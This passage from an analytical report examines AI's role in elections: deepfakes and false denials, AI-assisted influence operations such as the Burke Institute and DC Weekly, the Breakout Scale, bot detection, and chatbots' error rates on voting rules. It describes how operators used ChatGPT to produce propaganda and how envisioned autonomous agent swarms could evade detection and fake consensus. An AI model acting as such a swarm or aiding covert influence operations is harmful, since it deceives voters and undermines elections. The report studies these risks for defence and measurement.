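False alarms would make such denials more believable, because a candidate filmed taking a bribe could point to a single detector or chatbot that wrongly labeled the recording AI-made. Researchers can measure the effect of a denial by showing everyone a genuine recording and randomly choosing who also reads the politician's claim that it is fake. If the politician keeps more support in the group that read the claim, the false denial worked. Repeating the experiment with a written report of the same bribe would show whether video is harder to deny than text.

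The damage may extend beyond any one politician. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, which would make it hard to vote based on facts. Stanford law professor Nate Persily made a similar point in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), but he thinks AI is worsening a loss of faith in institutions that had already begun. A survey that finds low trust after a campaign full of AI ads therefore can't show how much of the distrust the ads caused.

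### Effects on opinions and votes

A deepfake might persuade people because it looks real or because of what it claims. To separate the two, an experiment has to present the same false story in several forms. Suppose support for a candidate falls by 6 points among people who see a deepfake of her insulting farmers, 5 points among those who see a misleadingly edited video, and 5 points among those who only read the story. The false story accounts for 5 of the 6 points, and the use of AI adds 1. If the experiment compared the deepfake only with no story, all 6 points would appear to come from AI.

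Kapoor and Narayanan expect the added effect of deepfakes to be small. They think misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message and so don't examine it closely, which is why crude edits and even video game footage can work. People on the other side are hard to convince however good the fake is. They note that this argument may apply best to polarised countries where the main parties can already reach most voters.

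The argument fits a video of a disliked politician saying something outrageous, but it fits the Connolly fake less well, because her supporters did not want to believe that she had withdrawn. They might have believed it because a familiar newsreader seemed to announce it, so realism probably matters more for fakes about whether and when to vote.

Deepfakes can also strengthen opinions without changing how anyone votes. The researcher Schiff told PolitiFact that the fakes of 2024 had "seemingly quite effectively" stirred up hostility between parties and helped reinforce misleading views of candidates. This was an observation about a campaign, not an experimental result. Ridout thinks ads may influence even voters who recognise them as AI-made, and that candidates may spend time rebutting them instead of presenting their own plans.

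There is even less evidence about actual votes. Connolly led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in a poll published the week before the election, and she won in a landslide. Turnout was 45.8%, up 1.9 points on the previous presidential election, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The fake clearly didn't change the winner, but it could have kept some of Connolly's supporters at home, since nobody knows what turnout would have been without it.

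In January 2024, fake Biden robocalls told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, and their effect is also uncertain. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the trick could work only on someone who believed the president was calling them personally.

Robocalls are easier to study than videos. American states record who voted, though not whom they voted for, so a researcher with the list of numbers called could compare the recipients' turnout with that of similar voters who got no call. Outsiders can see how many views a Facebook video received, but only the platform could tell them who watched it.

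## Automated accounts and covert influence operations

The fake RTÉ bulletin spread from a Facebook account that posed as a news service. Influence operations use many such accounts. Some are bots, which post using software, and others are run by hand. Outsiders often can't tell them apart, because a person can paste in AI-written text and a program can imitate a person's working hours.

### Inside a fake think tank

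OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted the International Burke Institute. This supposed think tank in Israel published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia.

The institute first needed a believable identity, so its website gave an Israeli street address and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. It also named UNICEF as a partner, but UNICEF denied this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

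OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. One article on migration named an Australian professor of food science as its author. Other texts seemed to be machine translations. One called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

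The operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotion. They had it write posts about the articles for five platforms, mostly in English, and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian. They also used it to reply to real people on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. One operator had it write German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another had it design logos for a dozen channels and summarise their activity in Russian. OpenAI's models did not write the website's articles, but another company's might have. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages.

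AI can also help run the accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

AI therefore makes writing, translation, illustration and account management cheaper. Getting real people to read and repeat the material is still hard, and most of the Burke Institute's posts received few views.

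### A propaganda site before and after AI

During the 2016 US election, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Language models can now do much of this writing.

The best evidence of what that changes comes from DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. Until 20 September 2023, the operators mostly copied articles from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News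 and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators had accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and Trump.

After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and on a wider range of topics. To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' main claims, with no statistically significant difference between the sets in persuasiveness or in the site's credibility.

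Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. The researchers also gave survey participants the articles to read, so the survey can't show whether AI helped the site find an audience. The site had plenty of text, averaging about 94 articles a day from April to November 2023, even including the months of copying.

The rewritten news probably served mainly as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. AI made the rewritten news easier to produce, but the study does not show that AI made the yacht story spread.

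### Measuring reach

Views and followers are easy to count but can be badly misleading. News reports put the Internet Research Agency's potential audience on Facebook at 126 million. Nimmo (2020) points out in *The Breakout Scale* that this figure covers only one platform and doesn't show how often anyone saw the content.

Operators can also make their audience look larger than it is. Before the 2026 midterms, Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of posts on X about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). AI-made clips showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats. In another case, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 under a different name and then did not post again until 2024. This suggested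 that the operators had taken over someone else's account, along with its followers.

A better measure counts only reactions from outside the operation. If a post has 500 likes and 480 come from the operation's own accounts, its genuine engagement is 20 likes. This works only if investigators identify all the fake accounts, because any they miss will be counted as real people.

Nimmo's Breakout Scale instead rates how far the material spreads from where the operators first posted it.

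| Category | How far the material spreads | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and faded within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported it |
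| 4 | Mainstream media | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, which led senior officials to resign |

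OpenAI placed the Burke Institute operation at the low end of Category Three. The operators posted on five platforms, which put the operation above Category One. The low view counts suggest Category Two, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI saw some signs that material was reaching real people. OpenAI reported no mainstream outlet or public figure repeating the institute's claims, so the evidence didn't support Category Four or Five. If most of the Telegram followers were fake, Category Two would be more accurate.

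The scale measures only potential impact, because a politician can repeat a claim without convincing anyone. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for those that don't. For example, an operator who privately persuades three journalists not to publish a story leaves no public evidence to rate.

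### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published by OpenAI on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that reached further. Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study India's relations with Latin America. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's Latin American staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The staff seem to have produced much of the centre's published research.

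The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

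The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a five and the Iranian one a four. None of the first five operations it exposed, in May 2024, had scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

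The higher scores don't necessarily mean that AI has made such operations more effective. The Iranian articles reached readers because editors accepted them, while the mass-produced comments mostly went unnoticed. The fake recordings are better evidence that AI can help, since at least some of the Russian campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and denials. But Nimmo's scale counts negative attention as well as positive, so a score of five doesn't show that people in La Paz believed their water was about to stop. OpenAI wrote that the campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI and "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

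### Who writes the takedown reports

These descriptions come from takedown reports, which companies publish after banning users. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can see what operators asked ChatGPT to write, including reports to their superiors. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that this evidence let OpenAI link Russia to campaigns nobody had previously attributed to it.

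OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it has an interest in showing that it catches abuse and that the abuse did little harm. It also rates the campaigns itself, and by June 2026 Nimmo, who devised the scale, was a principal investigator there. That month, OpenAI reported on foreign accounts that had joined the American debate over data centres. CyberScoop noted a more direct conflict of interest in this case, because OpenAI raises money to build data centres. OpenAI rated those campaigns one and two on the scale, and did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving opposition to data centres.

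OpenAI's reports contain little information about operators who use only other companies' models or run an openly available model on their own computers. The share of OpenAI's cases with low ratings is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all influence operations that fail.

### Counting bots in the 2026 midterms

In the month before the US midterms, researchers reported that Kremlin-backed groups were reviving tactics from earlier elections (Bond, 2026, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*). The research firm Graphika also found accounts from the Spamouflage network posing as American voters on X (ABC News, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). Such findings show that an operation exists, but they don't measure what share of the election debate is fake.

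In Georgia's race for governor, as many as one in four replies on X during periods that included debate week came from accounts that an analysis company classed as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). The accounts targeted both candidates, and hundreds showed signs of coordination.

That is a peak figure for replies, many of which few people read. It also depends on how often the company's method is wrong:

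true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the method flags 80% of replies from fake accounts and 25% of all replies. If it flags 5% of genuine replies, about 27% of all replies come from fake accounts. If it flags 20% of genuine replies, only about 8% do.

Bot detectors may be less accurate than their developers' own tests suggest. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests exaggerate detectors' accuracy because they compare bots with randomly chosen users rather than with genuine users who post just as often. Detectors trained on an earlier election can also fail when operators change how their accounts behave.

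Bots produced about a fifth of the election conversation on Twitter in 2016, according to *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026). That estimate covers the whole conversation about a national election, so comparing it with the Georgia figure doesn't show that bots have become more common.

### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of a more capable kind of operation. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to people's responses in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

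Older bots were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could avoid this by giving each account its own style and schedule. It could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Its accounts could spend months becoming familiar members of a community, and in conversation they could use persuasive methods that have worked in experiments.

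Schroeder and colleagues are particularly worried about false consensus, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to share it. Suppose 20 residents discuss a new bypass in a local Facebook group, with 12 against it and 8 in favour. Ten fake residents who support the bypass could make the count 18 to 12 in favour. The operation would stay in one community on one platform, so it would be only Category One on the Breakout Scale.

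According to the article, these harms depend on how people and platforms respond. People may grow more sceptical, move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets. Platforms have a reason to act if users start leaving, although fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. The researchers propose continuous monitoring for unlikely patterns of coordination, but accept that operators would learn to imitate real grassroots campaigns.

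In the operations that OpenAI exposed in August and October 2026, people gave ChatGPT instructions, ran the organisations and reported to their superiors, so these operations do not fit this definition. Requests for code to automate accounts are a step towards a swarm, but they don't show that anyone has built one that can run a campaign by itself.

### Failed operations and hidden ones

The best-known Russian operation of 2016 gives reason to doubt that such campaigns change many votes. Only 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content, and research Schroeder and colleagues cite found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That doesn't rule out a small effect, which could matter in a close race. The agency's attempt to stage rival rallies in Houston that year also drew few people, although it seemed alarming when it came to light. Nimmo notes that fewer than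 a dozen people came to one rally and an estimated 60 to the other.

Changing opinions may not be the operators' main goal. Clemson University researchers, including two who worked on the DC Weekly study, tracked invented stories about Zelensky from social media into Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the Clemson study measured whether Russian propaganda changed what people talked about. A voter who searches for a rumour spends time on it even if she rejects it, but a rise in searches doesn't show that votes changed.

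SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the effect of an influence operation by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without it. This is difficult because investigators usually discover an operation after it has started.

Investigators often catch operators through mistakes such as the notes on DC Weekly or the "Svetofor coalition", so more careful operators may have had more success without being detected. But going undetected isn't evidence that they succeeded. Swaying a national election would usually require reaching many voters, and people would probably notice claims that spread so widely, as they did in Bolivia, even if nobody knew who had started them. Undetected success is more plausible in a council race decided by 50 votes, where a few fake residents in a local group could affect the result and researchers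 are unlikely to be watching.

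## From error rates to misled voters

Several things have to happen before a chatbot's false answer causes someone to lose her vote. An Arizona voter whose ballot signature doesn't match would have to ask an AI search tool about the deadline for fixing it, get an outdated date and believe it. She would then have to not check with the county and turn up after the real deadline.

The share of adults harmed is therefore a product:

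share who ask × share of answers that mislead × share who believe them × share who don't check × share who act on them

Each share is a fraction of the people left after the previous step. Researchers have measured the first two shares fairly well for the United States, but they have indirect evidence about belief and checking, and almost none about what voters do next.

### How many people ask

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The survey's margin of error was 1.5 percentage points. Use was higher among adults under 50 (11%) than among those 50 and older (4%), according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (2026, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election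 information*).

Of these users, 40% had asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, the subjects that audits cover best. More had asked about candidates' positions (76%) or their lives and careers (65%), and 71% had used a chatbot to check something they had heard elsewhere.

The best British figures are older and come from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. It estimates that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. This is an upper limit because the question covered current affairs in general over the previous four weeks. When asked to pick their sources of political news from a list, only 9% of people picked chatbots.

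Many more people see AI summaries above search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults said in August 2026 that they came across them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Someone who read a summary while looking up her polling place might not say she had used a chatbot, so Pew's 8% probably misses some voters who got an AI answer. Nobody has published a count of these voters. Google replaced many of its election summaries with lists of links in early 2026.

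### How many get a misleading answer

Suppose that each of the 8% asked one question about voting. In the IFPG study that McQue reported, 5.9% of answers about voting logistics had errors that could mislead a voter. At that rate, about one adult in 210 (0.08 × 0.059 ≈ 0.0047) would get such an answer, or about 1.3 million people in a country of roughly 270 million adults.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

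| Who asks, and how much | Misleading answers | Adults who get at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 8%, one voting question each | 5.9% | 1 in 210 |
| Only the 40% of them who asked about voting, one question each | 5.9% | 1 in 530 |
| The same 40%, one question each | 12% | 1 in 260 |
| The same 40%, five questions each | 5.9% | 1 in 120 |

The 12% in the third row is ISD's rate of outdated or inaccurate answers in English. Its researchers thought all of these answers could mislead. In the last row, the chance of at least one misleading answer in five is 1 − 0.941⁵ ≈ 26%. That estimate is probably too high, because errors cluster. A tool that has missed a change in the law may get several of one voter's questions wrong and none of another's.

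The margin of error in Pew's 8% matters less, because if only that figure varied, the first estimate would still fall between about one in 180 and one in 260.

The estimates could also be too low. Pew finished its survey 16 days before the election, and some people will have asked a chatbot only in the last week. The figures leave out most readers of AI summaries.

On the other hand, many adults don't vote in midterms, so some misleading answers went to people who would not have voted anyway. The average error rate may also overstate the rate most users encounter, since Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors in the IFPG study, according to Bot Mutiny.

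All of these are estimates of how many people received a misleading answer, not of how many it misled.

### Believing, checking and acting

Most people who ask chatbots about politics seem to trust the answers. In the British survey, 87% of those who had done so thought the information was accurate. But in Pew's August 2026 survey, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

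Neither figure covers the errors that people missed. A reader may spot a false news story because she has already heard the correct version on the radio, but few people know the deadline for correcting a ballot signature before they ask.

The best evidence on checking comes from browsing records. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the March 2025 web visits of 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked. The researchers reran the participants' searches in April and found that about 18% of the 68,879 searches produced an AI summary.

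| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and someone who types the name of a website usually means to click on it. A summary may also have changed between March and April. The 1% figure is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing two kinds of search. But it covers every subject, and a voter might check a registration deadline more carefully than an actor's age.

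A voter can check a chatbot's answer without clicking a link, for instance by phoning the county. Many voters also use chatbots to check what they have heard from other people, so a false answer reaches them when they expect to catch an error.

There is very little evidence about the last step. In the British survey, 40% of those who had used chatbots for political information said it had affected whether they intended to vote, and 21% of these (about 8% of the users) said it had discouraged them. The survey didn't establish whether the information they had read was false.

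There seems to be no publicly documented case of a voter losing their vote because of an AI answer. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), US election officials worried mostly about what could happen. West Virginia's Secretary of State, Kris Warner, pointed out that seven other states have a Harrison County, so a voter who left out the state could get the wrong rules. New Hampshire's David Scanlan cited a real incident, the fake Biden robocall of 2024, but that was a deepfake, not a chatbot's mistake.

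The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has lost a vote this way. A clerk who turns away a late voter has no reason to ask where the voter got the wrong date, and the voter may blame herself. Someone who wrongly concludes that she can't register never meets a clerk.

Election offices could look for such voters. An Arizona county could count the people who tried to correct a signature in the two days after the real deadline, when the old rule would still have allowed it. It could then ask them where they had found the date, because some would have remembered the old rule or read it on an outdated web page, and the count alone would not show how many had been misled by an AI tool.

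### Whether a web search would have served voters better

Without a chatbot, voters would get their information elsewhere, and an ordinary search can turn up the same outdated page. The harm from AI search tools is therefore the difference between what people learn from them and what they would have learned otherwise.

Luettgau and colleagues measured this difference for policy issues. They asked 1,147 UK residents how much they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, half of them true and half false. Each participant then researched two randomly chosen topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again.

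Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. Researching a topic improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users.

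Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase knowledge "to the same extent" as search, which is a little stronger than their data support. They decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but their interval for the difference is wider than that range. The result is compatible with chatbots teaching people anywhere from about a third less than search to about half more, though it makes a large loss of knowledge unlikely.

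In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side or to agree with the user's existing views. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on people's beliefs compared with the ordinary version.

American researchers found much the same. In Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, people researched US crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than those without help, but not substantially more than Google users. Around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either an official digital voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to official guide information. BallotBot users answered detailed questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident.

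Most of Luettgau's team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one author worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their paper, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, suggested that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That seems fair for broad policy questions.

The same conclusion doesn't follow for voting rules. Thousands of pages discuss immigration, and someone who picks up one false fact among ten true ones has still learned something, but a voter who learns nine correct facts about postal voting and one wrong deadline may lose her vote. The British experiment also used chatbots that couldn't search the web, so it didn't test the errors that retrieval introduces or corrects. A closer test would randomly assign voters to look up their own state's rules with a chatbot, a search engine or the official website, then ask them what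 they would do and by when.

### What the Digital Services Act may bring to light

Companies could supply some of the missing figures, because they can see what people ask and which links they open. Under the DSA, the largest services must assess each year the risks they pose, including risks to elections. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the law, an independent auditor must also check their compliance at least once a year.

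ChatGPT came under these rules when the Commission designated it on 31 August 2026. The Commission gave it four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027" (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). News outlets reported different dates, with Stanciuc (2026) giving the end of November in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) giving the end of December.

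OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the ChatGPT figure covers only people who use its search function. They argue that OpenAI may also have to assess the rest of the chatbot as a "related system", but the Commission has not decided. The decision matters for elections because, in ISD's audit, most of the answers that models probably wrote without searching were inadequate.

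Google Search and Bing have had the same duties since 2023, and their record gives some idea of what to expect. Google's (2025) assessment of Search has one section on introducing AI Overviews and another on promoting accurate election information. Google's outside auditors made recommendations on how it assesses risks, and the company replied in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Microsoft has had less outside scrutiny on this point. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), the European campaign groups Liberties and EPD reviewed how companies assessed election risks, covering Google Search and Microsoft's LinkedIn but not Bing.

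Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published how often its AI tools answer voters' questions wrongly, how many voters ask, or how many go on to an official site. So far the assessments have been more useful for learning which safeguards a company says it has than for judging whether they work. The first EU-wide report on such risks drew partly on the companies' own documents and left fuller evidence on how well safeguards work for later editions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

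The Commission can penalise a poor risk assessment, but doing so takes time. In May 2026, two years after designating the shopping platform Temu, it fined the company €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

Researchers may learn more by asking for the data. Under the DSA, they can apply to a national regulator, which can require a company to give approved researchers internal data for studying risks to society. In one of the first such requests, AlgorithmWatch sought figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. These figures would improve on Pew's, which came from 900 volunteers. But access is not easy to get. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, six of which had been withdrawn.

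From January 2027, researchers can make similar requests about ChatGPT. The most useful figures would be the number of questions about voting in the weeks before an election, the share that ChatGPT answered without a search, and the share of users who opened an official link. Researchers could use the first figure to replace the assumption of one question per person with a real count.
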